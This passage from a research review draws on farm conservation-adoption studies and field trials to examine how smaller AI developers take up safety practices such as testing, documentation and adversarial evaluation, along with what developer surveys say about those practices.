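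A vote count sorts the results into positive, negative and not statistically significant. A result is positive if farmers with more of the characteristic adopted more, and if chance alone would produce a gap that large no more than 5 per cent of the time. A negative result meets the same standard in the other direction. For farm size, 63 of 253 results were positive, 10 were negative and 180 were not significant.

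A sign test counts how many results point in each direction, whether or not they are statistically significant, so it can detect a weak but consistent tendency that individual studies were too small to confirm. If farm size were unrelated to adoption, about half the results should point each way. Of the 194 usable results, 64 per cent pointed towards more adoption on larger farms. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 57 to 70 per cent, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

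Across all characteristics, 76 per cent of the results were not significant, 17 per cent were significantly positive and 7 per cent were significantly negative. These are weak findings for 35 years of research, but if nothing were related to adoption, only about 2.5 per cent of results would be significant in each direction. Some of the non-significant results may reflect small samples, so the 76 per cent does not mean that three quarters of the characteristics have no effect.

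| Characteristic of the farmer or farm | Results (studies) | Positive | Negative | Share pointing the expected way (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger farm | 253 (54) | 63 | 10 | 64% (57–70) |
| Seeks or uses information | 360 (32) | 80 | 10 | 69% (63–74) |
| Uses other conservation practices | 258 (30) | 57 | 12 | 68% (62–74) |
| Knows of the specific practice or programme | 58 (8) | 13 | 2 | 79% (66–87) |
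| Expects a higher yield | 29 (5) | 8 | 0 | 90% (74–96) |
| Aware of farming's environmental impact | 249 (5) | 28 | 18 | 52% (41–63) |
| Belongs to organisations | 109 (5) | 14 | 10 | 49% (40–58) |
| Faces higher input costs | 106 (4) | 14 | 16 | 49% (39–58) |

The expected direction is negative for input costs and positive for everything else. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the reviewers treated each result as independent even though results from the same study come from the same farmers. The five studies of environmental awareness supplied about 50 results each.

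Earlier reviewers had also found few characteristics that predicted adoption consistently. Prokopy and three co-authors concluded this in 2008 from 55 American studies, and Baumgart-Getz, Prokopy and Floress did so in a 2012 meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of separate studies. Knowler and Bradshaw (2007) found the same and were the only reviewers to draw on research from around the world. The agreement among these reviews provides less evidence than separate reviews would, because the 2012 analysis reused the data from 2008 and the 2019 review covers the same years again.

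### Knowing how against caring why

Farmers who knew about a particular practice or programme were more likely to adopt it, but those who knew that farming harms the environment were hardly more likely to adopt. Knowledge of a practice had a positive link with adoption in 13 results and a negative one in two, while awareness of harm had 28 positive results and 18 negative. This suggests that campaigns may do little to change behaviour by publicising a problem.

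Some kinds of general concern predicted adoption better. Farmers who saw themselves as stewards of the land, or as motivated by something other than profit, adopted more often (25 positive results and two negative, of 103). Broad environmental attitudes were borderline. The clearest pattern was for farms with steep, erodible or otherwise vulnerable land, where 82 per cent of results were positive. Economic models would predict this, because these farmers had a problem in their own fields and so had more to gain from adopting.

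The evidence linking knowledge to adoption has an obvious weakness, because farmers may learn about a practice as a result of adopting it or deciding to adopt it. A farmer who has grown cover crops for three winters will know a lot about them and probably expects them to be profitable. Another farmer may decide to plant them and go to a field day to learn how. Surveys that measure knowledge and adoption on the same day cannot distinguish this farmer from one who was persuaded at the field day. Only trials that give information to some farmers and withhold it from others can separate the two explanations.

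Membership of organisations did not predict adoption, but seeking information did. Prokopy and colleagues suggest this is because not every farm organisation promotes conservation. Counting memberships lumps together a watershed group and a lobby against water rules. Similarly, an AI developer's membership of an industry association would reveal little unless one also knew what the association urged its members to do.

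### Why larger farms adopt more

Larger farms have a good economic reason to adopt more. Learning to manage a practice takes about as long for 200 acres as for 2,000, so the bigger farm spends less time per acre. AI developers are in a similar position, since a $70,000 evaluation is a serious expense for a start-up with twelve employees but a minor one for a company with a thousand.

But part of the size effect may come from how researchers measured adoption. Most studies recorded only whether a farmer used a practice at all, and a farmer with more fields has more chances to use it. Suppose every field in a county has a 5 per cent chance of having a cover crop. A farm with four fields would have a 19 per cent chance of growing a cover crop on at least one of them, and a farm with twenty fields would have a 64 per cent chance. The larger farm would seem more willing to adopt cover crops, even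 though both farms treated each field the same way. Counting acres would have avoided this problem, but few studies did so.

Advisers may also have favoured larger farms. *The Somewhat Flawed Theoretical Foundation of the Extension Service* (2003) argues that extension agents concluded from the hybrid-corn study that they should win over innovators and let the practice spread from there. The innovators tended to be wealthy, so wealthier farmers got the help. Researchers also developed technology that only large, wealthy growers could afford, such as the mechanical tomato harvester. Several years after its release, 600 large growers controlled tomato production, down from 4,000 growers. If size predicts adoption because public bodies designed practices for large farms, redesigning those practices would help small farms more than urging them to try harder.

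### Whether cost really matters so little

The results for input costs fit economic theory least well. Higher costs were associated with more adoption in 14 results and less in 16, although they should discourage it. Having more labour available was associated with less adoption in 27 results and more in 13, even though extra labour should make a practice easier.

Only four studies measured cost, and they measured the price of farm inputs in general, including labour and machinery, rather than the price of the practice, so they don't show that farmers ignore cost. Higher input prices can encourage or discourage adoption. When fertiliser is expensive, a farmer has more reason to test the soil and apply less of it, but expensive labour is a reason to avoid a practice that takes more work. About 28 per cent of the cost results were significant in one direction or the other, slightly more than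 the 24 per cent for all characteristics. Real effects in opposite directions would produce that pattern, and so would a few unusual studies.

Surveys are also poorly suited to detecting the effect of a price that every farmer faces. In the early 1930s hybrid seed cost Iowa farmers about $6 a bushel, or $3 an acre. Sutch calculates that with corn selling at 32 cents a bushel, a farmer needed about nine extra bushels an acre to cover the cost of the seed. Field trials showed gains of only four to six. Cost must have deterred many farmers, but a survey could not have shown this by comparing those who bought the seed with those who did not, because both groups faced the same price.

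Price differences are easier to see between practices than between farmers. Bohlen and Beal observed that cheap practices generally spread faster. They describe a farmer who tested the weedkiller 2,4-D by buying a 69-cent can and trying it on his wife's flower garden. He could not have tried out a new milking parlour that way. Cost may therefore explain why soil testing is more common than building an expensive structure, but it may explain little about which farmers test their soil.

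Farmers who adopt a new practice can lose something that has no price. Many Iowa farmers took pride in choosing the best ears for next year's seed, and their neighbours respected them for it. Buying hybrid seed made that skill worthless. A questionnaire about input prices would not record that loss. Prokopy and colleagues complain that quantitative researchers have paid too little attention to barriers of any kind. Few studies measured social norms, meaning what farmers believe others do or expect of them, so the surveys cannot show whether a farmer holds back because the neighbours would disapprove of untidy fields.

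### What farmers intend and what they do

Researchers often ask people what they would be willing to do, because they can ask this before a practice is common. In *A meta-analysis of agricultural conservation intentions, behaviors, and practices*, Lu, Ranjan and colleagues (2022) checked whether the same characteristics predict intentions and actions. They covered the same 35 years of American research as the 2019 review, which most of them had worked on, so they were looking more closely at largely the same evidence.

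Attitudes predicted both what farmers intended and what they did. Farmers who already used conservation practices, or had used them before, were more likely to adopt, but no more likely to say they intended to. A survey of intentions alone would therefore have missed one of the better predictors of behaviour. Experience with one practice may make the next one easier, as it seems to have done with hybrid sorghum, which spread very quickly where farmers already grew hybrid corn. But some farmers may simply like trying things, in which case persuading a reluctant farmer to adopt one practice would not lead to a second.

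Lu and colleagues found that the same factors predicted adoption of nearly every type of practice: specific knowledge, a favourable attitude to the practice, use of other practices, seeking information, farm size and vulnerable land. The characteristics of the farm mattered more for soil practices than for managing nutrients or livestock. Whether farmers saw themselves as stewards mattered more for permanent practices than for operational ones, which are part of the farm's routine running.

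That last difference could matter for AI because much safety work is operational, including repeating tests and reading incident logs. If the farm pattern holds, the founders' convictions will explain lasting investments, such as a secure system for storing model weights, better than they explain whether anyone is still running the tests two years later.

### What a single survey misses

Farm surveys provide little information about those two years. Researchers usually contacted each farmer once, and more than half of the 93 studies relied mainly on postal questionnaires. They record a farmer who gave up cover crops last spring the same way as one who never tried them, although the two would need very different help. The characteristics that lead someone to start may differ from those that lead them to continue, but Prokopy and colleagues found little or no research on adoption over time.

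Farmers may also report more conservation than they practise, especially to a university or public agency that clearly approves of it. If well-informed farmers are better at recognising the approved answer, surveys will overstate the link between knowledge and adoption. Researchers could check some answers by inspecting the fields.

Researchers also controlled for different characteristics. Farm size and income tend to go together, for example, so a study that includes both may find a smaller effect for each than a study that includes only one. Some of the disagreement between studies may come from these choices rather than from differences among farmers. The researchers also all assumed that adopting the practice was a good decision for the farmer, which makes refusal look like a failing when it may have been sensible.

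### Three predictions for smaller AI developers

The farm results are too weak to predict what any one company will do, but they suggest patterns researchers could look for across several hundred smaller developers.

Practical knowledge should predict testing better than worry about AI does. To check this, researchers could survey developers that do not yet test their models for dangerous capabilities, asking how concerned they are about harm from AI and whether they can name a suitable test and explain how to run it. A year later, developers who could explain a test should be more likely to have started testing than those who could not, and this gap should be larger than the gap between worried and unworried developers. Asking before they start testing rules out the possibility that they learned about the test by using it. If concern predicts testing just as well, the farm result does not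 carry over.

Judging by the farm surveys, developers with more staff probably document the risks of a larger share of their models. The share is a better measure than whether a company has any good model card, because a company with forty models is more likely than one with two to have at least one good card. Researchers could test the prediction by sampling companies on Hugging Face, looking up their staff numbers and reading their model cards. Larger companies will probably have a smaller advantage by this measure than in a yes-or-no count, but still some advantage, because they can spread the cost of a template and a trained writer over more releases. If they have no advantage, small developers need less special help with documentation than the farm surveys suggest.

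Developers that already follow one safety practice should be quicker to adopt another, even if they are no more likely to say they plan to. A survey could ask companies of similar size which practices they follow and whether they intend to set up a channel for reporting incidents. A year later, researchers would check which companies have a working address for reports. If the companies that said they planned a channel are more likely to have one than the companies that already followed other practices, then asking AI developers about their intentions is more useful than it has been with farmers.

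## What AI developers say in surveys and interviews

Research on how AI developers handle risk is recent and relies mostly on interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI at companies, the earliest from 2019. The studies concern "responsible AI", a broad label for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Of the 161, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, and only two included a controlled experiment.

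Developers became more aware of these issues over the period, and more companies assigned someone to deal with them. But more than 120 of the papers report that companies often give this work lower priority than building and releasing products.

### How downstream developers handle failures

Downstream developers worry about many kinds of failure, but few look into a model's risks before choosing it. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) analyses interviews with 16 people who build software on pre-trained models. Seven worked at large organisations, three at medium-sized ones, five at small ones and one on an open-source project. The researchers asked about their concerns, actions and difficulties at every stage, from choosing a model to maintaining the finished product, then surveyed 86 other developers about the points that had come up.

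Nearly all the developers surveyed were concerned about risks. For example, 97 per cent rated the risk of biased, inappropriate or private material in fine-tuning data as very or extremely important. They varied much more in what they did about their concerns. The survey scores in this table run from 1 (never done) to 4 (a critical priority).

| Action | Interviewees who described it (of 16) | Average survey score |
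|---|---|---|
| Test for failures | 14 | 3.07 |
| Repeatedly refine the model or system | 11 | 3.04 |
| Keep clear documentation | 10 | 2.93 |
| Build a dataset for testing | 10 | 3.01 |
| Check and improve the data | 9 | 3.25 |
| Follow security practices | 9 | 3.24 |
| Work with other teams or experts | 9 | 3.09 |
| Collect users' reports of failures | 9 | 2.86 |
| Rely on the supplier's precautions | 8 | Not scored |
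| Filter inputs and outputs | 7 | Not scored |
| Monitor inputs and outputs | 7 | Not scored |
| Study the model's known risks | 5 | Not scored |
| Rely on popular models, datasets and libraries | 4 | Not scored |
| Examine what the datasets contain | 3 | Not scored |
| Work out who the users are and what could harm them | 3 | Not scored |

Three of the least common actions come at the start of a project: studying the model, examining the datasets and thinking about the users. Downstream developers have good reason to do these things early, because they can reject a badly trained model more easily than they can repair it. Gao and colleagues left these actions out of their survey because it covered only practices that at least half the interviewees had mentioned. The evidence that developers seldom take these early steps therefore comes only from interviews with 16 people.

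The high figure for testing also needs careful interpretation, because interviewees meant very different things by "testing". One picked some questions at random and checked whether the model gave safe answers. Another had software score the outputs and sent the worst to human reviewers. Documentation varied too, and one developer saw disclaimers partly as a way to avoid responsibility.

Gao and colleagues classified 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, to compare developers' worries with actual harm. Unreliable models featured in half the cases, irresponsible or unintended use in 31 per cent and malicious use in 28 per cent, with some cases in more than one category. Survey respondents had rated irresponsible use as the least important concern, and they tested for misuse less often than for bad model behaviour. Developers may be underestimating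 misuse, but the database mostly contains failures that reached the news, so it can't show how common each kind is.

### Start-ups with ethics principles

Many AI start-ups had written ethics principles well before ChatGPT appeared. Between January and March 2021, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI Development*, surveyed founders and other executives at AI start-ups. They approached 3,790 firms and received 225 replies, from firms averaging 36 employees. Of the 160 firms in their main analysis, 58 per cent had ethical principles for AI.

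Of the 93 firms with principles, 37 reported that they had turned down business because of them, 33 had stopped using some training data and 10 had dismissed an employee. Somewhat more than half reported at least one of these actions. Some of the others may have reported none because they never received an offer that their principles ruled out.

Start-ups that shared data with a large technology company were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, after adjusting for size, location and differences in who replied. They were also 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of their principles. The large companies may have demanded principles, or they may have preferred partners that already had them. We cannot tell which from a survey taken at one time.

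Firms that had deleted data or assigned staff to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, were also 24 percentage points more likely to have principles and 18 points more likely to have dropped training data on principle. The second result is weaker than it looks because a firm that deleted data to comply with the GDPR could have reported the same deletion as an ethical decision.

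The evidence on outside funding is contradictory. According to the working paper's abstract, start-ups with institutional investors beyond the seed stage were more likely to have principles, but in the paper's results they were 25 percentage points less likely. The positive link appears only as an extra effect (an interaction) for firms that had both institutional investors and pre-2020 funding. Adding up the coefficients still leaves those firms about 16 points less likely to have principles than firms with neither. The abstract of the published version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), keeps the links with data partners and privacy regulation but does not mention funding.

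Later data suggest that investors respond more to actions than to principles. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024), a conference presentation, reported 376 replies from 4,593 start-ups. Of those that replied, 59 per cent had principles. Having principles was unrelated to later funding, but start-ups that had dropped data, turned down business or hired minority programmers went on to raise more. Investors may reward such choices, or firms with good prospects may find it easier to refuse a sale. The presentation gives no survey dates or indication of whether the 376 replies include the earlier 225, so the 59 per cent figure may not independently confirm the earlier 58 per cent.

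Company size made less difference than one might expect. Bessen and colleagues report that about 75 per cent of start-ups with more than 50 employees had principles, compared with 60 per cent of smaller ones. Both figures are above the overall figure of 58 per cent, so they must come from a different set of replies. In the adjusted results, firms with ten or fewer employees were about as likely as the others to have principles.

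### Testing and principles are different things

Start-ups' principles were mostly about bias, privacy and fairness. The survey's follow-up questions were about diverse training data, bias training, expert advice and hiring women or minority programmers. A firm could do all of this without finding out whether its model would help someone write a cyberattack.

Few product managers report deliberately looking for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-management jobs. Only 14.2 per cent of survey respondents reported adversarial testing, or trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. More had taken steps to protect data privacy (46.9 per cent), used documentation or other ways to make the system more transparent (30.7 per cent), or audited their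 AI tools (25.4 per cent). About a fifth had done nothing on the survey's list.

The 14.2 per cent figure is a poor estimate for AI developers. Only a fifth of the respondents worked in information technology, and many others worked in manufacturing, retail or finance. Using generative AI at work was enough to qualify for the survey, and someone who uses a chatbot to draft product descriptions has little reason to test it by attacking it first.

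Adversarial testing was much more common where the employer had a policy on generative AI. The odds of testing (the chance that someone tests divided by the chance that they do not) were 14 times as high, after adjusting for firm size, industry and other conditions at work. For example, if 5 per cent of people whose employer had no policy tested, about 43 per cent of those whose employer had one would. A written policy may lead staff to test, but a company that already intends to test may also be more likely to write a policy.

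In a broader survey, *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) questioned 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Just over half worked at organisations with 100 or fewer employees. Of the 307 who had experience of developing AI, 68 per cent said they always or often considered ethics principles in their work. Specific checks were less common. Of 60 managers, 31 said their company regularly audited its AI systems for ethical compliance, and 44 per cent of developers and data scientists said they used regular audits and testing to reduce bias.

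Baldwin and colleagues also found that people at companies with one to five employees or more than 100 knew the least about both ethics principles and government initiatives such as the EU's AI Act. The difference by company size was statistically significant only for the initiatives. Very small firms may lack the time to follow policy, while large ones may leave it to specialists. If so, a training course might help a four-person firm but do little for a developer at a company with a separate policy team.

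### Reasons for not acting

Gao and colleagues asked interviewees to name their own obstacles, then asked survey respondents to rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Obstacle | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable methods | 7 | 4.13 |
| Too little money or time | 6 | 4.00 |
| Unclear policies | 6 | 4.01 |
| No suitable tests or benchmarks | 6 | 4.09 |
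| Too few staff | 5 | 4.26 |
| Poor documentation of models and data | 4 | 4.26 |
| Models that are hard to interpret | 4 | 4.17 |
| Difficulty monitoring and updating models | 4 | 4.08 |
| Lack of technical knowledge | 3 | 4.21 |
| Loss of performance or efficiency | 3 | 3.72 |
| No monitoring systems | 2 | 4.20 |

Respondents tended to agree that every listed item was an obstacle, so the survey is a poor guide to which obstacles matter most. Only two of the 16 interviewees mentioned a lack of monitoring systems, yet survey respondents rated it higher than a lack of money. People readily accept a plausible difficulty when a questionnaire suggests it, even if it has never stopped them from doing anything.

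The studies mostly measured perceptions of financial constraints. An interviewee at a small company told Gao and colleagues that the company had no big budget, but the researchers did not ask what testing would cost or examine any accounts. The 2021 start-up survey came closer to measuring real costs because it covered events such as refusing a sale, but it did not record their dollar value. A public body could not use these answers to work out how large a grant a start-up would need.

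Some developers also saw staff time as an obstacle. One interviewee had no safety specialist to turn to, and a tester told Baldwin and colleagues that the company lacked the resources and processes for risk assessments. These studies did not record the hours spent on an evaluation, which would have helped measure this burden. Gao and colleagues also treated time and money as a single obstacle, which makes it hard to tell whether a grant would help a firm that can't find anyone to hire.

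Delay came up mainly in the interviews with product managers. One told Smith and colleagues that promotions depended on shipping products, so stopping a release without saying how to proceed was a disaster. Delay can therefore hurt a manager's career as well as the company, and a subsidy to the employer might not remove that harm. The researchers did not measure how many days a safety check added. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, 10 of the 34 analysts who write requirements for AI systems thought ethics requirements hindered projects, while 20 thought they improved them. Those answers are also perceptions, but they suggest that many developers do not see the work as only a hindrance.

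The most common complaint among product managers was a lack of guidance. About 77 per cent of Smith and colleagues' respondents said it was unclear what responsible use looked like. That figure is doubtful because 27 per cent said they faced no challenges at all, and the two groups, which should not overlap, add up to more than 100 per cent. The complaint itself is still plausible. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees had to follow a rule that banned "untrusted" outside software libraries without defining "untrusted".

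Developers perceive a lack of guidance as an obstacle, but outsiders can check whether guidance exists. Gao and colleagues point out that researchers have already published many methods for testing models and reducing failures. Some developers may therefore have trouble finding or understanding this guidance. Economists would call that a learning cost, which an adviser could reduce without paying for the test.

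None of the studies measured the effect of customer demand. Neither Smith and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues included it in their lists of obstacles, so respondents could not choose it. Gao and colleagues' interviewees could have raised it, but it is not among the themes the researchers identified. A few remarks suggest that demand varies. A developer of banking software said customers cared especially about privacy, while a manager in Baldwin and colleagues' survey said the company built what clients required and could not control how clients used it.

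Half of Gao and colleagues' interviewees relied on their suppliers to prevent failures. An open-source developer said of choosing Meta's models, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side." The researchers did not check whether the suppliers had done the work that these developers assumed they had. Relying on a supplier can be sensible for general faults that a large company is better equipped to find. It is risky after fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's safeguards, or when the product has a use that the supplier never tested.

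### How far to trust the answers

Most developers whom researchers contacted did not reply. The response rate was 6 per cent in the 2021 start-up survey and 8 per cent in Impink's later data. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people through Hugging Face and interviewed 13 of them, then added five interviewees from their own contacts and discarded two unhelpful interviews. People who care about ethics are probably more willing to spend an hour discussing it. Bessen and colleagues adjusted for the responding firms' age and location but could not adjust for their interest in ethics. The 93 start-ups that reported having principles were about 2.5 per cent of those approached.

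Paid panels partly avoid this problem, but some people exaggerate their experience to qualify for them. Gao and colleagues, Smith and colleagues, and Baldwin and colleagues all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Gao and colleagues removed 42 of 130 recruits because they lacked experience or gave unconvincing accounts of their work, and two more for failing attention checks.

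The samples also miss some of the most important smaller developers. Only nine of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included participants in Asia, and Impink's survey excluded China. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so these answers reveal very little about the companies that publish those models.

AI developers are as likely as farmers to give flattering answers in surveys, and "considering ethics" is especially easy to claim because it leaves no record. Baldwin and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by not mentioning ethics when they recruited participants. Anonymity seems to have helped in at least one case, where a researcher admitted to lying in the ethics statements of published papers by repeating the same two sentences to deny any risk. Surveys are therefore not always less reliable than documents.

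### How the answers compare with farmers'

As with farmers, concern alone seems to do little to change what AI developers do. Awareness of environmental harm barely predicted conservation on farms, and almost all of Gao and colleagues' respondents were concerned, whether they did much or little. When 97 per cent of people rate a problem as important, their concern cannot explain why only some of them act.

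Knowledge looks more useful in both fields. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, developers who knew more about government initiatives considered ethics more often, even after adjusting for their experience and their knowledge of ethics principles. This result has the same weakness as the farm surveys, because people may learn about the initiatives after they become interested in ethics. Deng and colleagues describe developers who ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what they meant. Developers need to understand a tool as well as know that it exists, just as farmers need to know when to sow a cover crop as well as what one is.

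The link between privacy compliance and ethics principles also resembles a pattern among farmers, who were more likely to use a conservation practice if they already used another. A start-up that has assigned someone to handle the GDPR also has someone who can write principles. But the two patterns may have different causes, because the farmers had mostly chosen their earlier practices, while the start-ups were complying with a law.

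Developers can leave safety problems to someone else more easily than farmers can. A developer using a Meta model can assume that Meta has dealt with its faults, and may be partly right, whereas a farmer cannot assume that the seed company has dealt with runoff. Employees can also leave the problem to colleagues. Some of the product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed, mostly at larger organisations, thought other teams were handling responsible AI, and many looked to senior managers to decide. A farmer who answers a survey usually decides what to plant, and the founder of a five-person AI firm has similar control. Surveys of founders should therefore predict a firm's behaviour better than surveys of employees who need permission to delay a release.

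## Farm trials and programme evaluations on cost, timing and payment

Surveys cannot show whether an offer of help or money changes what producers do. Economists have tested this in Kenya, Mozambique and the United States by choosing which farmers received an offer.

### How a trial separates the offer from the farmer

Suppose an agency advertises half-price fertiliser, and 60 per cent of the farmers who respond use fertiliser, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. The discount may explain the gap, but the farmers who responded may also have been keener, richer or closer to the shop. Researchers can adjust for income and distance if they have measured them, but they can rarely measure keenness.

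In a randomised trial, researchers draw lots to decide who gets the offer. Lynch, Hellerstein and colleagues (2017), in *Gathering Experimental Evidence To Improve the Design of Agricultural Programs*, explain that this prevents unobservable characteristics from driving the results. Keen farmers, for example, end up in both groups in about equal numbers, so they raise adoption about equally in each. Apart from chance, any difference between the groups is the effect of the offer. Researchers have to count everyone who received the offer, including those who ignored it, because comparing only the farmers who accepted would mix the effect of keenness with the effect of the offer.

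### A small offer just after harvest

Fertiliser seemed to be a good investment for maize farmers in western Kenya. In trials on their own plots, half a teaspoon per plant, applied when the maize was knee high, cost about $20 an acre and produced about $25 of extra maize. The annualised return, allowing for labour, was 52 to 85 per cent. Yet *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2011) reports that only 40 per cent of the farmers in the study had ever used fertiliser.

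In interviews before the plot trials, under 2 per cent of farmers called fertiliser unprofitable, while 79 per cent said they did not have enough money to buy it. The second answer is puzzling because shops sold fertiliser by the kilogram, so a farmer could have started with a small amount. Duflo and colleagues suspected procrastination. In their account, farmers have money just after the harvest and intend to buy fertiliser later, but they spend the money before the next crop needs it. Of the farmers who had taken part in a demonstration programme, 98 per cent planned to use fertiliser in the following season, but only 36 per cent did.

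In a test of this explanation, field officers from a charity visited randomly chosen farmers straight after the harvest and offered them vouchers for fertiliser at the normal price, with free delivery. Farmers had to decide during the visit and could pay in maize. Delivery saved them a half-hour trip, a saving worth slightly less than 5 per cent of what the average buyer spent. In the first season, 45 per cent of the farmers who received the offer used fertiliser, compared with 34 per cent of those who did not.

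In the second season, the researchers varied the timing and the price.

| Offer | Farmers | Used fertiliser | Estimated effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price, free delivery, just after harvest | 179 | 38% | 16.5 |
| Full price, free delivery, at a time the farmer chose before harvest | 208 | 47% | 20.7 |
| Full price, free delivery, two to four months after harvest | 135 | 33% | 9.6 (not significant) |
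| Half price, free delivery, two to four months after harvest | 133 | 41% | 14.2 |
| No offer | 102 | 28% | – |

The estimated effects are larger than the raw differences between the groups because the estimates adjust for earlier fertiliser use, which happened to be more common among the farmers who got no offer.

Free delivery just after harvest therefore did about as much as free delivery and a 50 per cent discount a few months later. Duflo and colleagues describe the early offer's effect as greater in their introduction, but the difference is not statistically significant. The evidence that free delivery worked better early than late is only moderately strong. If timing made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time. Many farmers had already planted before the late visits, so they could use only one of the two kinds of fertiliser that season.

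The choices of farmers who set their own timing are further evidence of procrastination. Before the harvest, 44 per cent of them asked the officer to come back immediately after it. Farmers who trusted themselves to keep the money would have had no reason to pay early. However, the researchers' model predicted that 35 per cent of this group would use fertiliser, and 47 per cent did, so the kind of procrastination they describe does not fully explain the result.

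None of the offers had a detectable effect in later seasons. Farmers who had bought fertiliser early one year went back to buying it late, or not at all.

American farmers also seem to value money now much more than money later. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service describes a trial in which a farmland charity offered farmers $405 immediately or a larger sum nine months later. Of the 208 who replied, 87 per cent of those whose larger sum was $430 chose the $405, as did 60 per cent of those whose larger sum was $498. The average farmer behaved as if discounting future money at 34 per cent a year. A conservation programme might therefore spend less by paying farmers $800 an acre at the start than by paying $100 a year for ten years. The farmers already had dealings with the charity, though, and some may have taken the smaller sum to save it money.

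### Use after a subsidy ended

The Kenyan result suggests that a programme has to repeat its help every season. A trial in Mozambique was more encouraging. Carter, Laajaj and Yang (2021), in *Subsidies and the African Green Revolution*, studied a government programme that subsidised maize farmers for a single season, in 2010–11. Officials listed eligible farmers, and the researchers chose half of them by lot to receive a voucher for 73 per cent off a $117 package of fertiliser and improved seed, which left them $32 to pay.

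Only 41 per cent of the farmers who won the voucher lottery used their vouchers. Most of the others could not raise the $32, although officials had meant to list only farmers who could afford it. About 12 per cent of the losers used vouchers because officials did not follow the lottery exactly. Both problems make the effect of winning smaller than the effect of using a voucher.

Even so, winning the subsidy raised fertiliser use during the subsidised season and for the next two years. On the logarithmic scale that Carter and colleagues used, the later effect was about 40 per cent as large as the first. Winners' maize yields were about 23 per cent higher in the first season and stayed almost that much higher afterwards, though fertiliser left in the soil may explain some of the later gain. The subsidy also increased the use of improved seed, but that effect mostly disappeared by the later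 seasons.

Only fertiliser use lasted, plausibly because farmers learned from trying it. Two thirds of the farmers had not used fertiliser in the previous ten years, whereas improved seed was more familiar. After the subsidy, farmers who had won it expected higher yields from the package than those who had not. The Kenyan farmers lived in an area where fertiliser was well known, so buying it once more taught them little, and they were just as tempted to delay the next year.

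The two trials also differed in the size of the subsidy, but that is unlikely to be the only reason their results differed, because the half-price offer in Kenya had no detectable effect in the following season either. Mozambican officials had also chosen farmers they considered progressive, and a subsidy might teach less to farmers with no interest in new methods. Carter and colleagues cite an earlier study, without random assignment, that found no lasting effect from such subsidies.

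A subsidy is worth much more if farmers keep using what it paid for. Carter and colleagues estimated benefits of $1.80 for each dollar of cost when they counted only the winners' gains in the first season. Adding the next two years raised this to $5.90, and adding the gains of farmers who knew at least two winners raised it to $19.80.

### Farmers who are right to refuse

A farmer's refusal can be sensible even when average returns make it look foolish. Kenya's agriculture ministry recommended hybrid seed with two applications of fertiliser, but Duflo and colleagues report that this package brought low or even negative returns on ordinary farms. Doubling the half-teaspoon dose also lost money, adding $11.61 of maize an acre for $20.46 of extra fertiliser. A two-thirds subsidy would cut the farmer's cost for the second half-teaspoon to $6.82 and make it worth buying, even though its full cost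 would still exceed the value of the extra maize.

Returns also vary between farmers. Suri (2011), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, asked why many Kenyan farmers did not plant hybrid maize even though it greatly increases profits on average. About 90 per cent of the households in her survey had planted it at some time, so ignorance was not a good explanation. At least 30 per cent started or stopped using it between survey rounds.

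In the working-paper version, Suri (2009) estimated that hybrids raised yields by an average of 60 per cent, before counting the cost of getting to a seller. The gains differed across three groups of farmers. A small group would have gained the most, about 150 per cent, but did not plant hybrids because they lived far from seed and fertiliser suppliers. A larger group had lower but still high gains and planted hybrids every time. A third group had a net gain close to zero and switched in and out of hybrids as prices and supplies changed.

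A campaign to get every farmer to plant hybrids would therefore waste money on the third group. A road or a nearby shop would help the first group more than advice would. The figure for the first group is less certain than the others, because Suri had to use a statistical model to infer what non-users would have harvested with hybrids.

Suri agrees with Duflo and colleagues that farmers with high potential returns may not adopt, but Suri emphasises distance from suppliers, while Duflo and colleagues emphasise procrastination. If distance were the main obstacle, free delivery should have worked about as well late in the season as early. It appears to have worked less well late, which supports the procrastination explanation, though the late offer may also have had some effect. The two studies looked at different technologies, and both explanations could be right.

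### Reminders, defaults and ready-made documents

A reminder costs much less than a subsidy. The US government's Conservation Reserve Program pays farmers to take environmentally sensitive cropland out of production under long contracts. Landowners propose a price for enrolling their fields, and the government accepts the best offers. In 2012, officials sent reminder letters to more than 100,000 randomly chosen farms during the first week of a four-week enrolment period.

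Wallander, Ferraro and Higgins (2017), in *Addressing Participant Inattention in Federal Programs*, found that the letters worked for farmers whose contracts were about to expire. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, every 1,000 letters to these farmers produced 16 or 17 additional offers. Wallander and colleagues put the cost at $39 per additional offer, not counting what the government would pay if it accepted the offer. They estimated that regular reminders would bring in offers covering another 420,000 acres for a programme of 25 million acres. With more offers to choose from, the government could accept cheaper ones, and the simulated benefits were 20 to 90 times the cost.

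These farmers already knew the programme, and officials had told them that their contracts were ending. Some had evidently not got round to responding. The letters had no detectable effect on farmers who had eligible land but were not enrolled. Very few such farmers make offers, and some of the addresses may have been wrong. Adding the number of local farmers who had signed up, or praise for good stewardship, to the letters made no difference in either group.

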